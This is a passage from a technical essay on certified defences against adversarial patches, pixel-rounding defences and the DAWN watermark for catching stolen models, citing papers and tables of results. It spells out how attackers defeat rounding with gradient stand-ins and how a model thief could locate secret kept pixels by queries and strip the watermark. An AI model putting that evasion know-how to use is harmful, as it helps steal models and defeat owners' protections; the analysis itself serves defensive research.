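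Training a ResNet-50 on signs with two random masks raised its share of certified signs from 4.8% to 60.0%. Under an actual patch attack, the defence classified 85.7% of signs correctly with this model. With a normally trained model it classified 74.6% correctly, slightly worse than the 76.6% achieved with no defence.

### When the masked copies disagree

A system that can fall back on a human may only need a warning that an image carries a patch, and one round of masks is enough for that. The system warns whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the full image. If every masked copy of the clean image gets the right label, an attacker who changes the full image's label always triggers the warning, because the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the right label.

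That rule certifies nothing about an image if even one of its masked copies has a wrong label. An attacker could put the patch under that mask and make every other copy get the same wrong label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the network labels as 100 km/h under some masks. They noticed that the network often has low confidence in these wrong labels, and their method, HiCert, uses this.

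HiCert also warns when a masked copy gets the same label as the full image but the network's confidence on that copy is below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if the network's confidence is below the threshold on every wrongly labelled copy. If a patch then makes the network mislabel the image, HiCert warns, because the attacker cannot affect the copy whose mask covers the patch. If that copy has the right label, it disagrees with the attacker's label. If it has a wrong label, it either disagrees too or agrees with low confidence.

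On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of images, compared with 69.3% for the simple rule. However, false alarms rise from 16.0% to 48.6% of the ordinary images that the network labels correctly. A threshold of 1 would certify every image but also trigger a warning on all of them.

All these certificates start from a clean image, but a service that receives images from strangers doesn't know whether they are clean. It could run the two-mask test on whatever arrives, using the classifier's own answer in place of the true label. But if an attacker has changed an image's label, the image will always fail the test if its original passed, because masking the patch restores the original label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) can certify such images too, using up to four masks. If the masked copies disagree, the method looks for a first mask after which no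 three further masks change the label. That label would survive adding another patch anywhere. The clean original differs from the attacked image by one patch, so it must have the same label.

In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified the right label for 35.1% of the images that fooled the undefended classifier. With 32-pixel patches, it certified 24.8%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser that can apply the two rounds of masks to a network's internal features, certified none of them, though it certifies more clean images than MRCert does.

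The figures below are for ImageNet and a square patch that covers about 2% of the image and can sit anywhere:

| Defence | Correct on clean images | Certified | What the certificate promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting (2020) | 44.6% | 13.9% | The right label |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% | The right label |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% | The right label |
| HiCert (2025) | 82.5% | 82.0% | A warning if the label is wrong |
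| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% | The right label, checked on arrival |

PatchCleanser has remained the standard for classifiers that give one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to classifiers that give several labels.

### Hashing a few secret pixels

PatchCleanser and similar defenses work because a picture of a dog still shows a dog when one corner is missing. A keyed hash does not tolerate missing pixels in this way. Nearly all masked copies of a marked image would come out unmarked, as noisy copies would, so a second round of masks would have no agreement to confirm.

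The counting argument does carry over. Let the owner use the key to choose k pixels, once for all queries, and let M(x) be the list of their values. A change that misses them leaves M(x) as it was. For a change to s pixels that the thief picks without knowing the key, the chance of this is C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), or roughly (1 − k/n)^s, as in the vote. For a 28-by-28 image:

| Pixels kept | 1 pixel changed | 8 changed | 16 changed | 39 changed |
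|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 92% | 85% | 66% |
| 16 | 98% | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 49 | 94% | 60% | 35% | 8% |

The size of each change makes no difference. Turning one pixel from black to white alters the list 6% of the time with 49 kept pixels, whereas it would alter the output 25% of the time with 49 averages and random offsets in bins 64 levels wide.

Keeping pixels in blocks also helps here against patches. If the owner keeps 16 pixels in one 4-by-4 block, a 4-by-4 patch misses them 94% of the time, compared with 72% if the kept pixels are scattered. Against 16 changed pixels that lie far apart, the block does slightly worse than scattered pixels, with a 67% chance of a miss.

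This mapping fails when the whole image changes slightly. If a thief brightens every pixel by one level, all the kept pixels change and so does the hash. To prevent this, the owner has to bin the kept pixels, preferably with a secret offset for each. With bins 64 levels wide, a one-level shift leaves a kept pixel in its bin 63 times out of 64, and leaves all 16 in their bins 78% of the time, the same as for 16 averages.

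Random noise is harder to absorb, because a single pixel gets no benefit from averaging. The owner could also combine the two kinds of mask, by averaging 4-by-4 squares and keeping a secret 16 of the 49 averages. The table compares three mappings that each pass 16 binned numbers to the hash, with random offsets and bins 64 levels wide. It gives the chance that the output stays the same, ignoring clipping:

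| Change | 16 secret pixels | 16 secret 4-by-4 averages | All 16 averages with q = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 200 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| A 4-by-4 patch by 200, inside one square | 72% | 67% | 0% |
| Every pixel by 1 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Noise with standard deviation 10 | 12% | 60% | 75% |

Hiding pixels is the better protection against a large change in one place, and averaging is better against noise.

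Hiding pixels also forces the same decision on any two digits that agree at the 16 kept pixels, however much they differ elsewhere. On MNIST, about half the pixels lie outside the 20-by-20 box that holds the digit and are almost always black, so about half the kept pixels would give the hash almost no information. The owner can instead draw all 16 from the 400 pixels inside the box, but then a change to one pixel in that area has a 4% chance of hitting a kept pixel, up from 2%.

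### Finding the kept pixels

The percentages above assume that the thief knows nothing about which pixels are kept, but a thief can find them faster than the bin offsets. As in the search for the offsets, the thief starts with an image known to carry a false label and watches for the true label to return. This almost always happens when the thief turns a dark kept pixel white or a bright one black, because the pixel then moves into another bin.

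Testing the pixels in groups of seven takes 112 queries. At most 16 groups contain a kept pixel, and testing the pixels of those groups one by one takes at most 112 more. Together, these tests add less than 1% to the 25,600 queries the thief needs anyway. Changing seven pixels will occasionally alter the classifier's own answer, but the thief can repeat a doubtful test on a second marked image.

The thief then no longer needs to send pairs of near-identical queries. Setting the 16 pixels to black in every query puts all the queries in one cell, which is unmarked 99.6% of the time. The other 768 pixels are unchanged, so the classifier will still read most of the digits. The thief gets 25,600 true labels, and the surrogate contains no watermark. With averages, the thief would have to alter whole squares to do the same.

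A yes-or-no vote like the one over base offsets would remove this weakness. The owner would hash each pixel separately, together with its position, and mark every image with at least 429 yes votes out of 784, roughly 0.5% of images. Changing a pixel alters at most one vote, so the certificate is in L0 and holds even if the thief knows the key. The certificate is again small, guaranteeing that the typical mark survives changes to up to 4 pixels.

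The votes of different images would also be strongly dependent. Digits share their black borders, so under a given key they share the votes of about 384 pixels. Even if the other 400 pixels varied freely from image to image, an average key would mark only about 0.01% of digits, while a key whose border produced 20 extra yes votes would mark nearly 5%. Counting only the central 400 pixels would even out these rates across keys, but it would lower the typical certificate to two or three pixels.

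## Classifiers that see only rounded pixels

DAWN simplifies the image only for the hash, and the classifier still receives the original. Other researchers have given the classifier itself only rounded pixels, hoping that rounding would remove an attacker's small changes. Their mappings closely resemble masking and binning, and they have tested these mappings much more rigorously than anyone has tested M.

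### Feature squeezing

The closest earlier method is feature squeezing, in which Xu and colleagues round pixel values or apply median smoothing. They did not recommend either step as a defence on its own. Their detector scores each rounded or smoothed copy of an image by summing the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities for the copy and for the original. The score ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, for complete disagreement. The detector rejects the image if any score exceeds a threshold.

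On MNIST, a detector using a one-bit copy and a copy smoothed with a 2-by-2 median filter caught 98% of the altered images that had fooled the network, while rejecting 4% of ordinary digits. On CIFAR-10, a detector using three copies caught 85% of the altered images that had fooled the network and rejected 5% of ordinary images. Neither detector has a certificate, and the attacks in these tests were not designed to evade them.

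*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks that take the rounding into account. An optimiser searches for a small change that fools the network, checking after each step whether the rounded image is also misclassified. It restarts from random points to find smaller changes. Against one-bit rounding on MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image, but it needed larger changes. Their average L2 size was 984 grey levels, compared with 352 for a network without rounding. That is about 35 levels per pixel instead of 13 (root mean square). With two bits the average was 431, and with three or more the rounding made almost no difference. A 3-by-3 median filter did not force the attacker to make larger changes.

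He et al. also beat the combined detector every time. Xu et al. reran that attack with a different network and a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of digits. When they forbade changes above 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to any pixel, it succeeded on 1%. They also tried choosing the cutoff for one-bit rounding at random around 0.5, which is similar to using random bin offsets. This cut the success rate of the unrestricted attack from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared images against three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%.

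The 1% is a weak basis for trusting the detector, because the attack had no good way of steering through the rounding step.

### Steering through a rounding step

Most strong attacks on a classifier use the gradient of its error, which measures how fast the error changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Rounding the pixels breaks this procedure because a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves its rounded value the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

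*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a simple way around this. The attacker runs the image through the real rounding step to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. Because a rounded image is close to the original, the resulting direction is roughly right, and the errors tend to average out over many steps.

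Suppose one-bit rounding turns a pixel of 0.45 into 0, and the network's error would grow if that pixel were brighter. The true gradient is zero, but replacing the rounding with a smooth stand-in in the backward pass gives a gradient that points toward a brighter pixel. Three steps of 0.02 bring the pixel to 0.51, which rounds to 1. The attacker still has to use the real rounding in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times weaker or failed.

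They applied this and related techniques to nine uncertified defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six was a set of image transformations that included bit-depth reduction, and the attack defeated each transformation.

Another was thermometer encoding, which rounds a pixel to one of several levels and writes the level as a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no colour value could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale, but the new attack reduced that to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, the encoding had seemed to reach 80%. The attack reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training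 alone.

Athalye and colleagues did not attack the detector of Xu and colleagues, so their results are evidence against rounding as a defence but not against that detector. The stand-in remains a standard test. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls it a popular attack on defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it, and uses it in the same way, treating the whole cleaning process as if it changed nothing.

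### How much rounding helps, dataset by dataset

These attacks left open why rounding fails and whether a better choice of bins could save it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, investigated both. They start with the rounding rule of Xu and colleagues, written for k bins. For a pixel x between 0 and 1,

T(x) = floor((k − 1)x + 0.5) / (k − 1).

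With k = 2 the outputs are 0 and 1. With k = 8 they are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with neighbouring values about 36 grey levels apart.

For the backward direction they use a closer stand-in than the identity. It is a weighted average of the k output values, called codes, in which nearer codes count for more. The attacker knows both the network and the rounding rule. The table gives results for networks with ordinary training, where 256 bins means no rounding:

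| Images | Largest change per pixel | Bins | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76 levels | 256 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| | | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25 levels | 256 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| | | 2 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| | | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| | | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| German road signs | 8 levels | 256 | 97.4% | 7.8% |
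| | | 8 | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| | | 2 | 61.9% | 32.1% |

On MNIST, rounding pixels to two bins lets a network that otherwise fails under attack read three digits in four correctly, even though the attacker can change every pixel by almost a third of its range. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker can change each pixel by only two levels, eight bins raise accuracy under attack from 4% to 9% but lower accuracy on unaltered photographs by 11 points. Retraining the network on rounded photographs raises the 9% to 28%. With an adversarially trained network and changes of up to 8 levels, eight bins raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 45.5% to 46.8%.

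A rough count suggests why eight bins do so little to stop an attacker. If the colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph were evenly spread, about 11% of them, or some 340 of 3,072, would lie within two levels of one of the seven bin edges. The attacker can choose which of these to push across. Rounding removes changes that don't cross an edge, but a two-level change that does cross one becomes a 36-level jump in the image that the network sees.

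Chen and colleagues then chose the codes to suit the data. One method takes the most common pixel value in the training images as a code, removes all pixels close to it, and repeats until it has k codes. The other uses a standard clustering algorithm, which reached 48% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 38% for the first method. Neither method made the defence work on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network with 300 colours kept 91% to 93% accuracy on unaltered photographs but only 8% to 9% under attack.

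### Listing every image the attacker can reach

Testing a classifier with an attack gives only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. To guarantee a minimum accuracy, Chen and colleagues use the fact that rounding leaves an attacker only a finite number of possible images.

Let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel, and let c\* be the code nearest to a pixel x. The attacker can move x at most ε further from c\* and at most ε closer to another code c. If c starts out at least 2ε further away than c\*, it cannot become the nearest code. The codes that the pixel might reach are therefore those with

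|x − c| < |x − c\*| + 2ε.

With codes 0 (black) and 1 (white) and ε = 0.1, a pixel of 0.35 is 0.35 from black and 0.65 from white. White is reachable only if it is less than 0.35 + 2ε = 0.55 away, so the pixel always rounds to black. A pixel of 0.45 is 0.55 from white, within its limit of 0.65, so it could round to either. In general, a pixel is undecided if its margin, the distance to the nearest rounding threshold, is smaller than ε.

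The next step is to form every combination of reachable codes and have the network classify each resulting image. With two codes, an image with 12 undecided pixels can become 2^12 = 4,096 different rounded images. If the network labels all of them correctly, no attack within ε can succeed on that image, because any such attack produces an image that rounds to one of them.

The list doubles with each undecided pixel, so Chen and colleagues gave up on any image with too many combinations, setting the limit at about a billion for small ε and 34 million for large ε. They counted those images as uncertified. For the 10,000 MNIST test digits:

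| ε | In grey levels | Certified | List too long to check | At least one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 97.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 25 | 96.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 69.0% | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 25.0% | 74.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 76 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02% |

Accuracy on unchanged inputs is 98.1%, the same as for their adversarially trained network, so the certificates are probably for that network. The certified accuracy of 96.4% at ε = 0.1 beat the best earlier certified result they knew of, 94.2%, which needed a much more complicated method. By 2019 a method that retrains the network had reached 97.7%.

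The collapse at larger ε is mostly due to limited computing time. At ε = 0.3, only 0.02% of digits failed because the network misclassified a listed image. The other failures were digits that would have taken too long to check. Since the adversarially trained network with two bins kept about 97% accuracy under the paper's attack, its true accuracy against the best possible attack is between 4% and 97%.

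### Why digits work and photographs don't

The certificate takes little computation when few pixels are undecided, which depends on how pixel values are distributed. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or close to white. In the median digit, about 47 of the 784 pixels could end up in the other bin (presumably at ε = 0.3, the size that Chen and colleagues used in their attacks). In the median CIFAR-10 photograph with 300 colours, the number of reachable rounded images is about 300^276, which has 684 digits. The colours in these photographs don't form separate groups, and many lie close together along the line of greys.

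Chen and colleagues prove that rounding works in an idealised case where every pixel is a noisy copy of one of k true values. The true values lie at least Γ apart, the noise is at most Γ/8, and the defender's codes are within ν of the true values, where Γ is more than 16ν. After a change of up to 5ν, a pixel is at most Γ/8 + 6ν from its own code and at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from any other. Because Γ exceeds 16ν, the first distance is smaller, so the pixel always rounds to its own code. The network then has to tolerate only the error in the codes, which is at most ν, a fifth of the largest change the attacker can make.

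Without such gaps, accuracy and stability conflict. Chen and colleagues consider single-pixel images whose values, from 0 to 1, are divided into many narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer codes than stripes, each code covers both classes and the classifier is often wrong. With about as many codes as stripes, the codes are so close together that a small change moves a pixel from one to the next. They argue that ordinary networks assign other labels to inputs a tiny distance from most images, so any rounding fine enough to preserve accuracy leaves some of those labels within reach. They say the argument also applies to defences that work on patches instead of single pixels, which would include averaging followed by binning.

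### Adding noise before rounding

A small change can alter the rounded value of a pixel near a bin edge, and one remedy is to make the rounding random. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add Gaussian noise to every pixel and replace each noisy pixel with the nearest of a few cluster centres. They pick the centres at random from the image's noisy pixels, preferring ones far apart. Any existing classifier can then process the result, and a majority vote over repeated runs decides the label.

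Their certificate rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily one could tell two random sources apart from their outputs. It is zero when the sources are identical. Here the sources are the noisy, rounded versions of the clean image and of the altered one. Running both through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence. Let the lead be the probability of the right label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an attack can reduce the lead by at most √(2 × KL). The right label therefore stays ahead as long as

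KL < lead² / 2.

The lead cannot exceed 1, so the divergence always has to be below one half.

With noise alone, every pixel that changes by ε adds ε²/(2σ²) to the divergence, where σ is the noise level. At the MNIST setting of σ = 0.15, a change of 0.1 adds 0.22 per pixel, or 174 for the whole image, which is too large to certify anything. Rounding removes most of this divergence. With fixed centres at 0 and 1, a black pixel rounds to white 0.04% of the time, or 0.38% of the time after an attacker brightens it by 0.1. The divergence between these two cases is only about 0.0025 per pixel, but over 784 pixels it adds up to 1.9, which is still too large.

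Zhang and Liang therefore shrink the image first, dividing it into a grid of small windows and keeping only the brightest pixel in each. For changes of 0.1, this leaves 49 values. The sum in this example is then 0.12, and a lead above 0.49 is enough. Their actual bound has another term when the centres depend on the image.

On MNIST, this defence without the shrinking step kept 94.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. With shrinking, its certified accuracy was higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack at every size of change. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 4 levels, the defence kept 29% accuracy, while rounding to two bits kept 3%. This was under a strong attack that used a smooth stand-in and averaged 100 random gradients at each step. But the ImageNet certificates are non-trivial only for changes below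 a tenth of a grey level, and the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level. The certificates are this weak because the contributions of individual pixels add up, and large photographs have many pixels.

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, apply the same idea to patches, replacing each small patch with the nearest of a few typical patches from the same image. Averaging and binning also replaces patches, but it can choose only from 2^r flat greys. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, their version with overlapping patches reached 68% accuracy, compared with 20% for the best pixel-by-pixel setting they tried.

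Both the attack and the guarantee are open to doubt. The paper's description of the attack doesn't mention a stand-in for the rounding step or averaging over the noise, the two techniques that Athalye and colleagues found decisive. The paper also estimates the divergence by fitting a statistical model to samples, which doesn't prove a bound, and reports that the estimate is highly sensitive to how the model is fitted.

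### One changed bin is enough to change a hash

A hash can use coarser bins than a classifier. Chen and colleagues couldn't use two bins on CIFAR-10 without ruining their classifier's accuracy, but that limit doesn't apply to DAWN's hash.

The hash is much less stable than the classifier, though. The certificate of Chen and colleagues can cover an image with thousands of reachable versions, provided that the network labels all of them correctly. For a keyed hash, each version is a separate random draw. A digit with ten undecided pixels has 1,024 reachable versions. If the rounded pixels are hashed at DAWN's marking rate of 0.426% and the digit is unmarked, the chance that all its other versions are unmarked too is about 1%. The hash is certain to be stable only if no pixel is undecided. On CIFAR-10, even two bins would leave about 48 colour values per image within two levels of the bin edge,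 if the values were evenly spread.

The averaging mask also removes the property that made MNIST easy, which is that single pixels in a digit are mostly black or white and therefore far from the bin edge at 128. If a pen stroke covers half of a 4-by-4 square, the eight white pixels and eight black ones average 127.5. Brightening the image by one level raises the average to exactly 128 and changes the bin, although no single pixel is near the edge.

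For digits, the brightest pixel or the median of a square stays close to black or white, so either would handle slight changes to every pixel better than the mean. But a single white dot changes the brightest pixel of a black square, and the median has the weakness described earlier.

A classifier can safely take hash values as input if the hash usually gives similar inputs the same value. Locality-sensitive hash functions do this, unlike the SHA-256 used in DAWN. The simplest of them copies one randomly chosen bit of the input. *HashTran-DNN* (Li, Baral and colleagues, 2018) gives an Android malware detector many short codes computed with such functions. An attacker who alters a few features of a malicious app changes some of the codes, but the network can still recognise the app from the rest. In the paper's tests, this detector withstood four attacks that had made ordinary networks useless,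 though the attackers developed the attacks on their own networks and then transferred them.

The hash is safer than rounding in one respect. To get gradients through a step like rounding, an attacker replaces it with a smooth function that resembles it. Nobody without the key can write a smooth function that resembles HMAC. Moving an image towards a bin edge doesn't make it gradually more marked, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacks that defeated rounded classifiers therefore cannot find out which cells carry false labels.

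A thief who compares near-identical queries doesn't need a gradient, because almost any exit from a marked cell is enough. Anyone who knows q and r can work out the nearest exit. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible defence should assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and can send queries. By that standard, the owner has to treat q and r as public and only the key, and any offsets derived from it, as secret.

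## Using a network's own embedding as the mapping

Anyone who guesses the mask size and the bit depth can compute the output of masking and binning. By the 2021 version of their paper, Szyller and colleagues preferred a mapping that only the model's owner can compute. In that version, they mention masking and binning in one sentence, as one possible choice, and do not test it in any of the six appendices.

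### One bit per feature

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. The activations of a layer near the middle are often called an embedding. They represent useful features the network has learned, such as the presence of a curve in some region, and the last layers compute the label from them.

The mapping M turns each number in the embedding into one bit. In the paper's example, the layer has 100 features. The owner runs 5,000 training samples through the network and records the median value of each feature. To map a new image, M compares each of its 100 activations with the corresponding median and writes 1 or 0 depending on which side it falls. The keyed hash then receives these 100 bits instead of the image.

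Using the network's own embedding takes almost no extra work, because the API has to run the network anyway to answer the query and the owner stores only 100 medians. An autoencoder, the other option that Szyller and colleagues mention, would be a second network to train and run.

The median also uses the bits better than a single edge at 128, which few squares of an MNIST digit reach. It splits the training data in half, so each bit is 0 for about as many images as it is 1. The split can be uneven after a common type of layer that replaces every negative value with zero. If a feature is zero for more than half of the samples, its median is zero and the bit only records whether the feature is active.

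Setting a feature's threshold at its median balances the bit but can make it unstable. If most images have similar values for the feature, many lie close to the median, where a small change can flip the bit. An owner who wanted stable bits would put the threshold in a gap between groups of values, even if the bits became less balanced.

### Is the mapping as stable as the prediction?

Szyller and colleagues argue that the mapping should be about as stable as the model's predictions, because both come from the same network. A thief can compare the labels of two copies of an image, but a difference is evidence of a watermark only if the classifier would otherwise give both copies the same label. In that case, they argue, the network's embeddings of the two copies should be nearly the same too.

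A small change in an embedding can change its hash without changing the network's prediction. Suppose the score for "7" is twice the first feature plus the second, and the score for "1" is 4 minus the first feature. An image with features 1.02 and 3.00 scores 5.04 for "7" and 2.98 for "1". If a slight change to the image lowers the first feature to 0.98, the scores become 4.96 and 3.02, and the label is still "7" by a wide margin. But if the first feature is binarized at its median of 1.00, its bit flips from 1 to 0 and the new hash is unrelated to the old one.

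A prediction survives as long as one score stays ahead of nine others, and on digits the lead is usually large, but the mapping survives only if all 100 activations stay on the same side of their medians. Training encourages a large lead in the scores but does nothing to move activations away from the medians, which the owner computes only after training. Each median is therefore a bin edge like the one at 64 or 128, but for an activation. The embedding still depends only on the image, so the argument from chains of small steps applies to it too, and some images must lie right beside an edge.

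An owner who moves the bin edges into the network also loses the certificate that averages provide for each image. An activation's distance from its median is as easy to compute as an average's margin, but it does not convert to a number of grey levels, because an ordinary network has no useful limit on how fast an activation can change as the pixels change. Leino and colleagues trained their classifier so that its class scores had such a limit. The middle layer would need similar training before the embedding mapping could have a useful certificate.

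### The consistency test

Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping on 10,000 MNIST inputs, 121 of them watermarked, making 10 perturbed copies of each input at each of five perturbation sizes. The predicted label and the output of the mapping both stayed the same for between 73.9% and 93.0% of the copies of watermarked inputs, depending on the perturbation size, and for more than 85% at sizes up to 0.1.

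Robustness is best measured on the watermarked inputs alone. The key selects cells without regard to their stability, so a marked digit should be no more likely to leave its cell than an unmarked one. But a marked digit that leaves its cell almost always gets its true label back, while an unmarked one nearly always stays unmarked. The fraction of changed labels would therefore be much lower over all 10,000 inputs than over the 1.2% that carry the watermark.

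Those percentages come from only 121 images, each copied ten times to make 1,210 trials. Copies of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, because some images lie close to an edge and others don't. At a rate of 85%, the standard error is 1 percentage point if all the copies are independent and just over 3 if the copies of each image always agree.

For a thief in the MNIST-5L case, who needs to bring the number of surviving marks below 55, the figures mean roughly the following. The last column treats every copy as an independent trial:

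| Copies that keep label and mapping | Marks exposed by one copy per image | Marks left of 109 | Copies per image to leave fewer than 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.0% | 8 | 101 | 10 |
| 85% | 16 | 93 | 5 |
| 73.9% | 28 | 81 | 3 |

That is a large improvement on the plain hash, which loses nearly all 109 marks to a single copy. The margin is smaller than it looks, though, because a surrogate does not memorise every false label it receives. In the worst of the six extraction experiments, 66% of the planted labels survived. At that rate about 54 of 81 would survive, and the owner needs 55 to prove theft. However, the last column is too favourable to the thief. Images far from any edge may survive all ten copies, so reaching the same result would take more queries than the table shows.

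#### What a size of 0.1 means

The text describes the perturbations as δ ≤ 0.1 without specifying the kind of noise. The unit is presumably the range from black to white, so 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. It matters a great deal whether this limit applies to each pixel or to the whole image.

If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, the image looks grainy, and the total change has an L2 size of about 2.8. If 0.1 is the L2 size of the total change, each of the 784 pixels moves by less than one grey level on average. The perturbation is 28 times as large under the first reading.

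How the embedding compares with masking and binning depends heavily on which reading is right. If q = 4, r = 2, and 20 squares contain ink with evenly spread averages, all of the bins stay the same for about 29% of noisy copies under the first reading and about 96% under the second. So the embedding, at 85% or more, is far more stable than averages under the same noise on the first reading, and somewhat less stable on the second.

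The results are also hard to explain if the 100 features behave independently, because each bit could then flip in only about one copy in 600 for all 100 to survive in 85% of copies. Either the activations of digits are far from their medians, or the features move together, or the noise was slight. The first two could well be true of MNIST, which networks classify easily, but might not be true of the photographs and traffic signs that the other protected models classify.

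### Random copies and chosen ones

A test with random perturbations shows how the mapping behaves when a client adds untargeted noise, but the mapping can behave very differently when someone chooses the change deliberately.

Consider a feature that is a weighted sum of 784 pixels. If every pixel receives independent noise, most of the individual shifts cancel. If each pixel instead changes in proportion to its weight, the shifts add up, and a change of the same L2 size moves the feature √784 = 28 times as far as noise typically does. Deep networks can have a similar gap. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) shows that small adversarial changes fool a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 on most images in both the training and the test set, while random changes even ten times as large mostly leave the label unchanged. A network that passes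 a noise test can thus have a decision boundary close to most images. The hash is likely to be more fragile than the labels in that experiment, because it changes if any one of 100 activations crosses its median.

To aim, however, a thief must know where the edges are, and the embedding's edges are harder to find than those of bins on averages. A grid of bins has flat, evenly spaced edges, so a thief who locates one edge for each of the 49 squares, with about 490 queries, can predict the cell of any image. The embedding's edges are curved surfaces whose shape depends on all the weights in the first half of the network, so finding the edge nearest one marked image helps little in finding the edge nearest another. Even a good surrogate need not reveal the edges, because it learns to return the same labels, which doesn't require its middle layer to be arranged in the same way.

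The thief might still use a surrogate indirectly, by training a rough copy on the first few thousand answers and searching for input changes that disturb the copy's middle layer as much as possible without changing its label. The thief could then send the changed inputs to the API. Testing with noise doesn't show whether changes that disturb one network's middle layer also disturb another's, so that would need a separate experiment.

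The thief also doesn't have to keep the change small. To compare two queries, the thief only needs the classifier to give both the same label, and many large changes leave the label alone. Moving a digit one pixel to the right flips pixels between black and white along both sides of every stroke, but a person or a good classifier still reads the same digit. Thickening the strokes or tilting the digit by a few degrees also changes many pixels without changing how the digit is read. An embedding probably tolerates these changes better than a fixed grid of squares, because networks learn to ignore them to some extent, but stability for δ up to 0.1 doesn't guarantee stability under these changes.

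Chakraborty and colleagues' objection about similar queries is therefore too strong when a thief adds a little noise once, but it may well hold when the thief sends many copies or chooses the changes carefully.

### Too coarse or too fine

Szyller and colleagues warn that a mapping that is too fine separates inputs that differ only slightly, so the comparison attack still works. They worry less that a client will probe for regions that a coarse M groups together, because synthetic inputs behave unpredictably. This argument is stronger for the embedding than for averages or single pixels, where a thief can deliberately build images that land in a known cell. But it addresses only the search for regions, and coarse cells also cause problems when clients never probe.

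In the consistency test, 121 of 10,000 inputs were marked, or 1.21%, which is nearly three times the 0.426% of the MNIST-5L case. A higher marking rate in that test could explain the difference, and so could a mapping that puts many digits into few cells, because marking one cell marks every digit in it. If the digits were spread evenly over 275 cells and the marking rate were 0.426%, the marked share would vary from key to key with a standard deviation of about 0.39 percentage points, and 1.21% would be only two standard deviations above the mean. An owner could settle the matter by counting how many different 100-bit strings the 10,000 digits produce.

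There is reason to expect the digits to crowd into few of the 2^100 cells that one hundred bits allow, because a network's layers progressively discard whatever does not help to separate the classes. In a layer close to the output, most images of a "3" may produce nearly the same activations. Later layers are therefore likely to give more stable bits but spread the digits over fewer cells. In the extreme case, a mapping that returned the predicted class would be exactly as stable as the prediction but would have only ten cells, one for each digit. If the cell for "3" were marked, every customer who sent a "3" would get a wrong answer.

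Crowding would also weaken the proof of theft. The owner's calculation for the 109 false labels treats each match as an independent event with a chance of 1 in 10. But marked images in one cell receive the same shuffle of the probabilities, so if they look alike they tend to receive the same false label, and an innocent model that misreads one may misread them all in the same way. In an extreme case, 110 marked inputs might fall into ten cells of 11, with each cell matching or failing as a block. An innocent model would then look stolen if at least five cells matched, which has a probability of about 0.16%. The real risk would be lower, because a good classifier usually returns the true label and so would match a false one less than 1 time in 10. Still, the limit that Szyller and colleagues set for one test is 5.4 × 10^−26, and the owner cannot claim to meet it without knowing how the marks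 are spread over cells.

Their extraction experiments do not resolve this. According to the experimental setup, M was the identity in every experiment, although the consistency test plainly uses the embedding. Li and colleagues conclude from the extraction results that a surrogate that does well on test images also reproduces the watermark well. That holds for marks scattered at random, as the plain hash scatters them. Marks clustered on similar images with similar false labels might be easier for a surrogate to learn, since they form a pattern, but also easier for a thief to notice. They would also do more damage to an honest customer whose images resemble them.

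### Keeping the mapping fixed

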